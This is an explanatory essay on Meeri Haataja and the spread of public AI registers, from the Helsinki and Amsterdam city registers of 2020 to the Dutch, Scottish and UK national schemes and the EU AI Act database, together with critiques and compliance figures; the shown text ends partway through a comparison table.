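# Meeri Haataja and the spread of public registers of government AI

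## The Helsinki and Amsterdam registers of 2020 and the case made for them

An AI register is a public, searchable list of the artificial intelligence or algorithmic systems that a public body uses, with structured information on each one. Amsterdam and the Dutch government call it an "algorithm register". An entry is the page that describes a single system, such as a library chatbot. The schema is the set of fields to be completed for each entry, such as purpose, data, risks and a contact person. It lets readers compare systems and see which fields officials left blank.

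The older way to learn about a government algorithm is a freedom-of-information request, which usually depends on someone already suspecting that the system exists. Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023), in *State of the Evidence*, a literature review from the Open Government Partnership, call such requests reactive and registers proactive. With a register, the agency is expected to describe the system before anyone requests it. The American requests they review had poor results. Fink collected 73 requests that mentioned an algorithm or source code, and agencies handed over the material in only 21 cases. Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 requests about six prediction programs and obtained both the algorithm and substantial detail on its development for just one. The agencies often had nothing to hand over, probably because the vendors held the information.

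In September 2020 Helsinki and Amsterdam became the first cities to open public AI registers. Both registers ran on software from Saidot, a Finnish company that Meeri Haataja co-founded and leads.

### Haataja and Saidot

Haataja came to the subject from corporate data work. She was a data scientist in telecommunications and later a consultant at Accenture, according to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute for research on the internet and society that made her an affiliate in 2019. She then led AI strategy at OP Financial Group, Finland's largest financial services company, and its preparations for the EU's data protection law. She also chaired the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme, which submitted its final report in March 2019. In that post she started a challenge in which more than 70 organisations committed to using AI ethically. At the IEEE,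 an international association of engineers, she chaired a programme to create ethics certificates for autonomous systems.

Certificates and pledges both depend on organisations choosing to take part, and Haataja took an early interest in why they would. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why Do Companies and Cities Invest in AI Ethics and Governance* (2019) summarises an essay in which she named finances, reputation, compliance and contractual requirements as motives. She wrote that companies were asking for standards and regulation because these would make algorithms a more predictable business.

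Saidot sells the kind of register that Haataja recommends, so she also comments on registers as an interested party. In December 2020 its product was a back-end platform, the register itself and an interface for publishing it, which the company hosted. The industry analyst Nygren Modjeska (2020), in *AI registers*, knew of no other vendor in the field.

### The launch of 28 September 2020

The two cities presented beta versions of their registers, with eight entries between them, at a European policy summit on the future of the internet. Helsinki's five entries were four chatbots and a system for managing the city library's stock (The Next Web, 2020). *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reports that the chatbots recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Amsterdam listed an automated parking control system, a tool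 that sorts residents' reports about problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimates the probability that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists.

An entry described the datasets behind the system, how the city used it, what staff did with its output, and how the city had checked it for bias and risk. VentureBeat reported that entries also gave the name, department and contact details of the person responsible, and a way for residents to send comments. This was more than New York had achieved with its task force on automated decision systems, which was set up in 2017 and ended with members complaining that they could not get information about the algorithms city agencies used.

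Both cities defined AI broadly. Amsterdam included software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions or decisions or to give advice. Helsinki went beyond machine learning to include simpler programs that the public might take for AI even if experts would not, a spokesperson explained in The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities*. The eight entries covered only a small part of what these definitions included. DataEthics.eu's *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* counted more than thirty AI projects then under way in the two cities. Amsterdam intended to list all its algorithms eventually, but no rule required departments to submit them. Haataja confirmed to The Batch at the time that agencies were, for now, "doing it voluntarily for building and retaining trust".

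### The holiday-rental entry, field by field

Of the eight systems, the holiday-rental algorithm had the most serious consequences for the people it affected. DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam trials algorithm to track down illegal holiday lets* (2020) appeared in February 2020, the same month the city had to withdraw €400,000 in fines over holiday rentals. A Dutch court had also just stopped SyRI, a government system that linked records from several agencies to list people suspected of housing or social security fraud. Legal experts interpreted the ruling as allowing councils to use algorithms, provided they were transparent and limited in their approach.

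The Dutch national Algorithm Register describes the system in an entry titled *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. The current version of the entry dates from September 2025 and listed the system as "out of use". Its fields follow the later national schema, so it is a better guide to the system than to the exact page Amsterdam published in 2020.

The purpose field begins by stating that a resident may let a home for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and must notify the municipality. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected breaches, and the city has too few inspectors to follow up every report at once. The algorithm calculates a risk score for an address only when a new report comes in, and staff use the score to decide which reports to investigate first.

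The entry's data section lists three groups of records. The population register supplies residents' names, dates of birth and the dates they moved in or out. The buildings register supplies the type of dwelling, floor area and number of rooms. The city's own case files show the findings and outcomes of earlier investigations and whether the person who made the report was anonymous. The model was trained on five years of such cases.

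The method listed in the technical field is random forest regression. A decision tree sorts cases by a chain of splits on the data (such as whether the floor area is above a certain size, or whether there has been an earlier case) and assigns an estimate to each end point. A random forest builds many different trees and averages their estimates, so the result depends less on the quirks of any single tree. A second method, SHAP, then compares each address's score with the average score and attributes part of the difference to each input. This shows the employee how much each fact raised or lowered the score.

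The field on human intervention is the most informative. The algorithm has "a substantial influence" on the order of work, but it does not establish whether a breach has occurred. An inspector and an enforcement officer do that after desk research, a visit and a debriefing. To keep staff from trusting the score too much, the city appointed someone to monitor the algorithm, wrote work instructions and ran workshops on the risks.

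A resident who read all this would understand the procedure well but would not learn how often the algorithm is wrong. The passage on performance explains how the developers limited overfitting, a model's tendency to memorise its training cases, but gives no error rate. The entry also doesn't compare errors between groups of residents, although the data include names and dates of birth. The field for the reasons behind the choice of algorithm is blank. The impact assessment field is also blank, though a link further down leads to a related document on the city's site.

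### The argument of the white paper

Haataja set out the reasoning behind the registers in the 2020 white paper *Public AI Registers*. Amsterdam Smart City, the city's innovation platform, lists her co-authors as Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio, the project manager for data and AI at the City of Helsinki. The City of Amsterdam hosts a summary of the paper's argument.

Democratic governments are open, and they let the public voice opinions on what they do and how they use public authority. That openness should extend from the acts of officials to how governments automate those acts. Citizens are therefore entitled to current, understandable information on how algorithms affect their lives and on the grounds for algorithmic decisions. Governments do not yet meet this expectation, and a public register would be one way to do so. Producing this information with technology suppliers and publishing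 it should become standard procedure in every government AI project.

The step from human to automated acts is hard to fault. If a council owes the public an account of how inspectors choose which homes to visit, it still owes one when a model does the ranking. The step from the citizen's entitlement to the register is weaker, because an entry describes a system in general, while "the grounds on which algorithmic decisions are made" can also mean the grounds in one person's case. The holiday-rental system provides those grounds in its SHAP overview, but the register entry mentions only the employee as a reader of that overview. The white paper promises explainability "when applicable", which leaves open whether an individual can demand it.

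Haataja and her co-authors ask governments to disclose information on eight subjects for all their algorithmic systems. The intended readers are participants in public debate, independent auditors, individual citizens and civil society. DataEthics.eu adds journalists, researchers, politicians and the civil servants who keep the documentation. The white paper's summary does not match readers to subjects, so the matches in the table are inferred from each subject's content.

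| Subject | What it should let a reader find out | Readers it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and impacts | Why the public body uses the system and whom it affects | Citizens, politicians |
| Accountability | Who answers for the system and how to reach them | Citizens, journalists |
| Datasets | Which data the system learned from or draws on | Auditors, researchers |
| Data processing | How the system turns data into a result | Auditors, researchers, technical staff elsewhere in government |
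| Non-discrimination | How the public body checked for unequal treatment | Civil society groups, affected residents |
| Human oversight | What staff do with the result and whether they can overrule it | People facing a decision, auditors |
| Risks and mitigation | What could go wrong and what the public body did about it | Politicians, auditors, civil servants |
| Explainability | Whether anyone can account for a particular result | People facing a decision, auditors |

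No single text can suit all these readers, so Helsinki published in layers. On the City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* page, visitors could choose between quick overviews and more detailed information. Valderrama and colleagues doubt that this is enough, and ask who can form a critical judgement of a system from what a register contains. Civil servants may be the most dependable audience. An agency that has to fill in eight subjects must first find out the answers, sometimes from a supplier, and that work is useful even if no citizen opens the page. Murad (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, an MIT thesis with Amsterdam as its case study, treats a register both as a way to disclose information and as a governance framework that coordinates the parties who must supply it.

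### Information, feedback, participation and trust

The white paper and the launch statements combine several aims that can succeed or fail separately. The most modest is information, which lets a resident discover that a system exists and read how it works. Feedback requires a channel and someone to receive it. Both cities provided a channel and invited residents to take part in research that might influence later systems. Participation goes further and gives the public some say over what the city builds. Haataja and her co-authors were careful to write only of a hope that the register would become "a catalyst for meaningful democratic participation".

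Haataja gave trust as the aim of the agencies' voluntary effort, and the cities had the same aim. Rautio told Wray that wide use of AI depended on maintaining trust in the city's activities, and that Helsinki had created the register for this reason. This aim is in some tension with the first. An honest entry on a badly designed system ought to lower trust in that system, and a register that did so would be informing the public well. A city that measures success by rising trust has a reason to list less contentious systems, such as chatbots, first. The white paper uses the phrase "mutual trust", which at least implies that government has to earn the public's trust.

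### Floridi's praise and the "Dutch Comfort" critique

Less than a month after the launch, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed both registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He liked that the entries dealt with ordinary matters like parking and maintenance reports, because this presented AI as a utility that a city can govern under the principles it already applies to other services, without another code of ethics. He also thought the format was easy to extend, since a city could add systems one by one, other cities could copy the model, and all of them could learn from each other which kinds of AI worked. He approved of the partnership with Saidot because, he argued, city administrators know their services well but often lack the technical skill to turn that knowledge into a public register.

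Floridi thought openness alone might not produce trust. He wrote that trust also needs accountability, so feedback should have "some real teeth", and residents should be able to help design a service at the planning stage instead of commenting on a finished product. He also argued that the registers would improve what officials do with AI even if nobody checked them, because knowing that someone may be watching is enough.

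In *Dutch Comfort*, whose title refers to the consolation that things could be worse, Cath and Jansen (2021) drew on their doctoral fieldwork in the Netherlands to reply to him. They called the registers a laudable first step and hoped the experiment would succeed, but they objected to judging it by its aspirations. The registers held eight entries, which they described as largely uncontentious. None covered law enforcement or welfare, where algorithms had done the most harm. Earlier in 2021 the Dutch government had fallen over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

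"Uncontentious" fits the library chatbot better than the holiday-rental algorithm, which uses personal data to rank residents' homes for investigation. Unlike SyRI, the algorithm starts from a report about a particular address, but it is still an enforcement tool. Cath and Jansen are more persuasive about what was missing. Amsterdam listed only systems that the municipality itself ran, so a resident who took the register for a full list of the algorithms used in the city would have been misled. The parking entry left out the scanning vehicles that private companies drove through the same streets. Another entry, added after the launch, covered a crowd-monitoring experiment, but the register omitted the police trials of facial recognition in the same places.

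Cath and Jansen also did not expect the gaps to close. The government had revealed little about how SyRI worked even when campaigners took it to court, and they doubted that officials would have volunteered such a system for a register. Between January and August 2021, Amsterdam also removed two entries from its list, including the crowd monitor, which had measured whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the COVID-19 pandemic. The monitor's page remained online but no longer appeared on the homepage, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why.

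This was the basis for their charge of "ethics theater", an idea they borrowed from security theatre, which means visible measures that make people feel safe while providing little or no protection. A register that covers harmless systems well can make oversight look stronger than it is. It can also accustom the public to AI in government before anyone has debated whether a given task should involve AI at all. In their account, registration comes too late for that debate because the city discloses a system only after building it.

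The disagreement with Floridi is largely about his claim that the thought of being watched can restrain officials. It can do so only if the system is listed, and under a voluntary scheme the official's own department decides whether to list it. Even listed systems, Cath and Jansen point out, are scrutinized by only a few underfunded experts, civil society groups and journalists, and research on oversight has often found such scrutiny too weak to hold the powerful to account. Floridi offered no evidence that it is strong enough, though a register less than a month old could hardly have supplied any.

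The white paper predates the critique but answers part of it. It recommends that a register cover all of a government's algorithmic systems, so one without welfare or policing falls short of Haataja's own standard. It also defines a register as "archivable" and says the record should run from a system's development to its dismantling. By that definition, Amsterdam should have kept the crowd monitor on its list, marked as discontinued and with a reason. Nygren Modjeska reported in December 2020 that Saidot was considering ways to build registers into clients' development process and to collect residents' comments while a system was still an idea. That would meet Floridi's request for co-design and some of the objection to disclosure after the fact. The white paper's summary urges governments to make registration standard procedure but names nobody who could require a reluctant police force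 or welfare office to comply.

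## From two cities to national registers, 2021 to 2026

The white paper left open who could make a reluctant agency register its systems. National governments began to provide that authority in 2021, though not all of them followed the example of Helsinki and Amsterdam. Scotland bought its register from Saidot, and the Dutch government worked with Amsterdam on a national one. The UK government wrote its own standard and credited neither city in its accounts of how the standard came about.

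### The British standard of 2021

The UK published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021, fourteen months after the two cities opened their registers. The ATRS is a template that a public body fills in for each algorithmic tool and then publishes. Each entry is called a "record".

The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *Does your city use AI?*, connects the standard with earlier reports on bias in algorithmic decisions by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds as background the exam scandal of 2020, when an algorithm estimated grades for pupils who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic and favoured those at private schools. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* attributes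 the design to collaboration with public bodies, industry and academics, and to a study of public opinion. A British record covers much the same ground as a Helsinki entry, but this evidence does not show that the British standard was based on Helsinki's register.

At the launch, the Cabinet Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) gave priority to tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and to tools that affect decisions, could affect the public and meet certain technical criteria. Public bodies tried out the template in the first half of 2022. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, the pilots produced six records, from central administrations, regulators and police forces. Policing was one of the fields that Cath and Jansen had found missing from the city registers. The British team also spoke with nearly 100 representatives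 of private companies, since suppliers often hold the information that a record needs. It published a revised version in January 2023, but taking part remained voluntary.

### The Dutch national register

The Netherlands opened a national Algorithm Register in December 2022, after the House of Representatives had called for one. Its link to Amsterdam is well documented. In the Dutch government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, says the ministry involved Amsterdam from the start because the city already had long experience with a register. She calls that experience, together with the city's internal work on responsible use, an "important inspiration". The article does not mention Saidot's software.

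By April 2026 more than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms, compared with eight entries in the two cities at the 2020 launch. The ministry wanted to reach 1,600 during 2026. The article mentions this target and "participating" organisations, but no legal duty to publish. An average of two or three algorithms per body may be accurate for a small municipality but is harder to believe for a large agency.

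Amsterdam merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025, which cut the city's management costs and gave readers a single place to search. The city now describes its systems in the national schema, as in the holiday-rental entry.

Officials on both sides play down publication as an achievement. Kewal calls registration "just the starting point" for a discussion about safeguards, including whether to stop using some systems. The ministry has asked the government's internal audit service to examine how organisations experience the process and how consistently they fill in their entries. In Amsterdam, departments follow a step-by-step quality procedure that starts with the question of whether the city should want the technology at all. Cath and Jansen had complained that registration comes too late for that question. Amsterdam's procedure puts it to project teams at the right time,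 but not to the public.

### The Eurocities schema

If every city chooses its own fields, residents cannot easily compare registers and software cannot combine them. Eurocities, a network of large European cities, published a shared schema in January 2023 to solve this problem. Amsterdam and Helsinki were involved, along with seven other cities that Wray (2023) names in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*: Barcelona, Bologna, Brussels, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia.

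Eurocities explicitly based the schema on the two cities' example, then had a data expert test and validate it with specialists from the participating cities. Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) also keeps the white paper's idea of a record that covers a system's whole life and can be archived.

The Ajuntament de Barcelona's *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023) lists the data used to train a system, the legal framework and human supervision among the main fields. The white paper's eight subjects already included datasets and human oversight, but the legal framework had no heading of its own. This field matters to anyone who wants to contest a decision because it shows which law the public body relied on.

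The schema is free and open-source, so a city can adopt it without buying Saidot's product, though the city still needs somewhere to publish the entries and staff to write them. The schema made registers easier to start, but it didn't oblige any city department to contribute, and Eurocities has no power over its members.

### Scotland: Saidot's software and a ministerial mandate

Scotland's register has the most direct connection to the city registers, because the same company, Saidot, built them. In its AI strategy of March 2021, the Scottish Government promised a register within two years. Saidot designed the first version through CivTech, a programme in which companies develop answers to problems set by public bodies. The CivTech challenge cost £236,989, according to the Scottish Government's 2024 reply to a freedom-of-information request, *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register,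 National Strategy for Economic Transformation*. By then the government had also paid £97,320 under a contract to manage, develop and maintain the register, bringing the total to about £334,000.

The register opened in March 2023. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register Launches*, a post by the government's chief data officer, Tom Wilkinson, quotes Saidot on the register's purpose. Saidot wrote that democratic governments must give citizens clear information on how algorithms affect their lives and on "the reasoning behind algorithmic decisions". The white paper makes a similar argument, but the post does not name Haataja.

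One of the first projects was a service from the company Connecting You Now, meant to give disabled people better access to public services. Its product manager, Jora Gill, said the section on risk had made the team think harder about biased data and models that do not work as intended. Gill had an interest in praising the process, since the entry was also expected to help the company demonstrate trust in its product. Still, the account supports the view that filling in the fields can be useful even if few people read the result.

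The Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, which brings children at risk before a panel called a children's hearing, described plans at a much earlier stage. It was considering AI to schedule hearings, answer participants' questions or support decisions. A reader could object to the use of AI in decisions before anyone had built it. *Scottish AI Register* (2025), the UK government's page about the site, confirms that the register covers systems from conception to retirement and lets the public send feedback on them. The register also offers both general descriptions and technical detail, as Helsinki's did.

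Scottish ministers made the register mandatory in 2024. When someone asked for the internal discussions about becoming the first part of the UK to do so, the government replied that there had been none. It said the mandate was part of a long-term strategy, prompted by growing awareness of AI's possible effects on citizens and a wish to lead in open government.

The mandate had not brought full coverage by the end of 2025. The Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), a December 2025 reply to a request for information, said that public bodies must record all AI use that is not centrally delivered, as well as systems still in development, and that work to expand the register's use was "ongoing". The requester had also asked for a list of the AI systems in operation. Officials pointed to the register because no other central list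 existed, so citizens have no central record of any system that a public body leaves out. Officials refused a separate question about suppliers, saying the search would cost more than £600.

### How the ATRS became mandatory

The UK government's own *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) dates the British duty to 6 February 2024, when the government mandated the ATRS across all departments. Other sources give later dates. The Scottish Government's reply gives January 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* also gives 2025. UKAuthority's *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard* quotes the announcement, which also promised to extend the requirement to the broader public sector over time. The rollout started with most ministerial departments and the tax authority in March 2024, and the detailed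 rules followed on 17 December.

Those rules cover ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and arm's-length bodies (public agencies at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The duty therefore covers welfare, through the Department for Work and Pensions. For councils and local police forces, the ATRS is only a recommendation.

A body covered by the duty must publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". A program that only scores or sorts cases for an official counts if it meaningfully assists the decision. One published record covers a tool that helps the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit first. Amsterdam's algorithm did much the same job for holiday rentals.

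Whether a department must publish a record depends more on how it uses a tool than on the technology. It must publish one if it uses text recognition to read handwritten application forms, because the program might misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances, but not if it uses the same program to digitise an archive. Models that forecast overall demand for a service are normally out of scope, since they do not lead to decisions about individuals. Assistants such as Microsoft Copilot are also normally out of scope when civil servants use them to summarise meetings.

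The duty starts when a tool reaches the pilot stage. A team may publish earlier, but if it doesn't, the British public can learn of a system later than the Scottish rules intend. When a department retires a tool, it should update the record and mark it "Retired", which Amsterdam did not do for its crowd monitor.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. The first is a short summary for the general public. The second gives details across eight sheets, including who is responsible, how the tool fits into a decision, what humans check, which models and data it uses, and what the risks are. Version 4, from May 2025, separates the data used to develop a model from the data the model processes in operation. It also works better for purchased products and language models, which the department may have had no part in training.

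To decide what to exempt, officials imagine that they have written a complete record and that someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. They publish what they would release, and they remove or describe in broader terms what they would black out. They publish nothing only if they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. They can also write "EXEMPT" and a reason in a field, so that readers see what is missing.

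Officials can apply the test easily because they already know the law. Under this test, the ATRS does not require a department to reveal anything it could lawfully withhold if someone requested it. Readers gain mainly by learning that a tool exists without having to ask. The policy takes a stricter tone on commercial secrets. It states that suppliers who sell tools for decisions about the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and that departments should make this clear when they invite bids.

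The ATRS has no statutory backing. In *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Ian Murray (2026) called it a policy mandate that the government enforces through spending controls. He wrote that a team requesting money for a tool within scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. Guidance from a year earlier, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is less strict. Under it, only teams whose requests carry a high risk rating or need closer control must explain how they will comply, and answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. Teams that need no new money face even less pressure to comply.

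### Slow publication, and the catch-up of 2025

Compliance was low when the mandate began. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that only eight of the 32 bodies in its survey always or usually complied with the standard. Computer Weekly noted that the repository then held seven records, while government had hundreds of AI-related contracts. Not every contract corresponds to a tool the standard covers, but the gap was too wide for that to explain much of it.

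A year later MPs were still dissatisfied. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) counted 33 records as of January 2025 and concluded that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. The committee gave the technology department six months to report which departments were complying and how it would address the gaps. A February 2025 article in Computer Weekly put the total at 47 and compared hidden algorithms in health, welfare and justice to a "Kafkaesque nightmare".

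By May the total had reached 59, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The records covered systems as varied as the Met Office's weather supercomputer, a tool Camden Council uses to find tenants falling behind with their rent, and the system that automatically issues the energy department's rebates on fuel bills. Camden was under no obligation to publish its record. In July the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, gave Parliament a higher figure.

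| Date | Published ATRS records | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2022 pilots | 6 | OECD OPSI |
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| February 2025 | 47 | Computer Weekly |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| July 2025 | More than 70 | Clark |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

In November 2025, Murray told Parliament that there were "over 36" records (*Public Sector*, 2025). That figure was probably out of date, because the Government Digital Service had counted 59 six months earlier.

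*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that departments met their main deadline. The government had promised that by the end of 2025 they would publish records for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year. The promise did not cover arm's-length bodies, though in July the Government Digital Service had begun helping them map their tools. It also relied on departments to identify their own tools. Murray acknowledged in February 2026 that no central mechanism counts every AI tool in use, so nobody outside government can work out what share of the total the 125 records represent.

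The delay also caused problems for people who asked for information in the meantime. Someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions about the AI tools it planned to publish through the ATRS. The department withheld the information under section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information that a body intends to publish later. In the ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, ruled in September that the department could not rely on that section. Registers are meant to make such requests unnecessary, and the ruling makes it harder to use a planned register entry as a reason to refuse them.

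The ATRS has itself become a model. Estonia's government translated and piloted it, and British officials are considering recommendations for the next version from a group of international experts.

### Kela's register of 2026

Kela, the agency that pays Finland's social security benefits, published an AI register on 11 February 2026. The register resembles Helsinki's in featuring chatbots, but Kela (2026) mentions neither the city nor Saidot in its announcement. It instead cites its sustainability policy and its principles for responsible AI, which it revised in autumn 2025 to meet the EU AI Act.

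Kela lists every AI system it has in production use, including Copilot and an assistant that helps staff with Microsoft programs, both of which a British department could leave out. The entries are short. According to the customer chatbot's entry, specialists wrote all the answers in advance, the AI only matches a question to one of them, and Boost.ai supplies the technology. Kela assesses data protection and security before it introduces any system, but the entries don't include the findings or any error rates.

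Kela's staff use machine translation mainly for international cases and debt recovery, and someone checks each translation before it is used in a decision. Kela wants to use AI as much as possible in benefit decisions by 2035.

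## Haataja on the EU database and what the law became, 2021 to 2026

The registers in Scotland and Whitehall depend on government policy, which ministers can change. The EU wrote registration into law instead. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which provided for a single public database of high-risk AI systems for all member states.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

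The Act gives most of its duties to providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. Both definitions are in Article 3 of the amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a welfare office buys a program to assess benefit claims, the office is the deployer and the software company is the provider. If the office builds the program itself, it is both provider and deployer.

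A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III. Only the Annex III systems belong in the database. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. The Commission expected 5–15% of all AI systems to be high-risk. Probably none of the eight systems in the first Helsinki and Amsterdam registers would qualify, since Annex III does not mention parking, library stock or holiday rentals.

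Under the 2021 proposal, the provider alone would fill in the entry, before selling the system or putting it into service. The entry would list the provider's contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, the countries where it was available, the instructions for use and a declaration that the system met the Act's requirements. Anyone could read the entries, including those for policing, migration and border control, though providers in these fields could leave out the instructions.

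Such an entry would tell a resident that a benefits program existed, but not whether the local welfare office used it. In *Ensure consistent and meaningful public transparency* (2023), AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, called this a loophole that would undermine the database's purpose. The group wanted public authorities to register every use of AI, whatever its level of risk.

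### The "golden secret" of the 2021 proposal

Haataja assessed the proposal with Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2022), they supported most of the bill and called the database a "well-hidden, golden secret". They expected it to become an important means of public oversight. They also thought the Commission had not explained the database's purpose clearly enough, so they listed its likely benefits and burdens for each group.

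Deployers could compare products and check that a supplier's system complied with the law. Researchers, journalists and campaigners could see which companies sold what, follow the market over time, and connect an incident involving one system to similar systems elsewhere. Supervisory authorities would gain the same overview of the market. People affected by a system could check that it was legal.

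Haataja and Bryson listed drawbacks only for providers. Providers would have to submit entries and keep them up to date, though this would take little extra work because the law already required them to write the documents. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk system would cost €6,000–7,000 on a typical €170,000 project, or about 4%. Haataja and Bryson worried more about exposure than paperwork, because an entry could attract customers but would also be read by competitors and critics.

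The benefit Haataja and Bryson list for people affected by AI systems is doubtful. For most high-risk systems the provider assesses its own compliance, so a reader of the database can check only that the provider has declared the system lawful. They write elsewhere in the article that no end user can take full responsibility for judging whether a complex AI product is trustworthy.

They proposed changes to what the public would see in the database. Providers of any AI system should be able to register voluntarily, with detail in proportion to the risk. A small company whose product suddenly became popular might want to register before the law required it, and they thought courts should count the effort in its favour if something later went wrong. They also wanted the Commission to combine the database with the transparency requirements of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms,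 because they worried that companies would exploit gaps between the new digital laws.

The remaining proposal concerned the instructions for use, which the provider gives to the deployer and would also publish in the database. The draft required these instructions to specify the system's input data only "when appropriate", and Haataja and Bryson wanted to delete that condition. A system can give poor results when an office feeds it records unlike those it was designed for, and without the specification, neither the office nor an outside researcher can easily spot the mismatch.

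### Fines, affected people and out-of-date documents

The draft let each member state decide whether to fine its own public authorities for breaking the rules. Haataja and Bryson called this loophole "simply unacceptable". Public bodies account for many of the prohibited and high-risk uses, so exempting them would weaken the law where it mattered most. The exemption would also be unfair to suppliers, who would face penalties while their public clients had less reason to carry out duties such as human oversight.

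They also noticed that the draft did not guarantee affected people a role in developing high-risk systems. The Commission's own expert group had recommended involving them, but the draft let providers and deployers decide. Haataja and Bryson suggested only that the Commission review whether affected communities had enough say, for example in writing the technical standards. The request was mild, given that Haataja had co-written the white paper expressing the hope that registers would encourage democratic participation.

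They expected organisations to struggle most with deciding who is responsible for the documentation and how to keep it current over a system's life. They recommended that organisations use AI registers to keep systematic records of all their systems, with automated tools to collect the information. They advised against writing separate versions for regulators and the public, because these would soon stop matching. Instead, readers should be able to start with a simple description and find more detail in the same documents, as in Helsinki's register. The adopted Act requires providers and public-authority deployers to keep their entries up to date, but it sets no interval for checking them.

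### The 2023 article: exemptions, consultation and complaints

In May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament adopted a long list of amendments. In *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, Haataja and Bryson (2023) welcomed some of them, including the word "deployer". They had recommended that word in 2022 because the draft's "user" could also mean a member of the public. But a new test for high-risk systems alarmed them.

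Under this test, a system used for an Annex III purpose would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". The provider would judge this itself. If it decided the risk was low, it could send the supervisory authority a one-page notice and start selling the system without meeting the high-risk requirements. The authority would have three months to object.

Haataja and Bryson thought this undermined the list, which the Commission had based on evidence of harm. It would help providers who did not want to comply, and authorities would need many more staff to check the notices. They preferred a narrow but definite list. Although a definite list also covers harmless tools used in a listed field, such as a program that sorts job applications by file type, the proposed test left the decision to providers, who would save money by finding no risk.

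Haataja and Bryson also opposed a duty on deployers to consult the public. Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, notify the supervisory authority and involve representatives of affected people, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies. Employers would also have to consult workers' representatives. Haataja and Bryson supported consultation in general but thought it "overly demanding" to require it for every deployment. They argued that hiring changes lives whether or not a company uses AI, so rules on worker consultation belong in labour law. If the AI Act added burdens that applied only to AI, they said, companies would claim that their software was not AI.

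This argument fits poorly with the participation that the city registers were meant to encourage. It is strongest for a company buying recruitment software, which might relabel a product to avoid a costly procedure. A welfare office that plans to rank claimants is exercising public authority over people who cannot choose another provider, and the white paper's case for registers rested on that kind of power. Haataja and Bryson do not treat the two cases separately. A duty limited to public authorities would have addressed much of their concern about the cost to business, and it would have let residents object before a system was in use. Their position is still consistent with the 2022 article, where they asked for participation in proportion to the risk and did not propose a general duty.

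However, Haataja and Bryson changed their minds about individual complaints. In 2022 they defended the Commission's decision to leave out a complaints procedure, arguing that members of the public lacked the information and technical skill to evaluate a system. Providers, deployers and authorities would do the monitoring instead, and Haataja and Bryson hoped these groups would open channels for feedback. In 2023 they described a right to complain as "long awaited by many (including us)". They gave no reason for the change, but the later position is easier to defend. Someone who complains to a regulator only needs to report what happened to them, not prove that a system breaks the law, and the regulator can demand the technical documents.

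In the same article, Haataja and Bryson supported Parliament's plan to require providers of foundation models to write extensive documentation and register the models in the EU database. Foundation models are general models that companies adapt for many different products. Haataja and Bryson thought the plan would help companies that build high-risk systems on these models meet their own obligations.

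### What the adopted Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The table compares it with the positions that Haataja and Bryson took.

| Haataja and Bryson's position | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open the database voluntarily to all AI systems (2022) | No such option for providers; a recital says private deployers of high-risk systems may register voluntarily |
| Join it to Digital Services Act transparency (2022) | No joint database |
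| Always publish input-data specifications (2022) | Article 13 keeps "when appropriate", but most public entries must briefly describe the system's inputs and logic |
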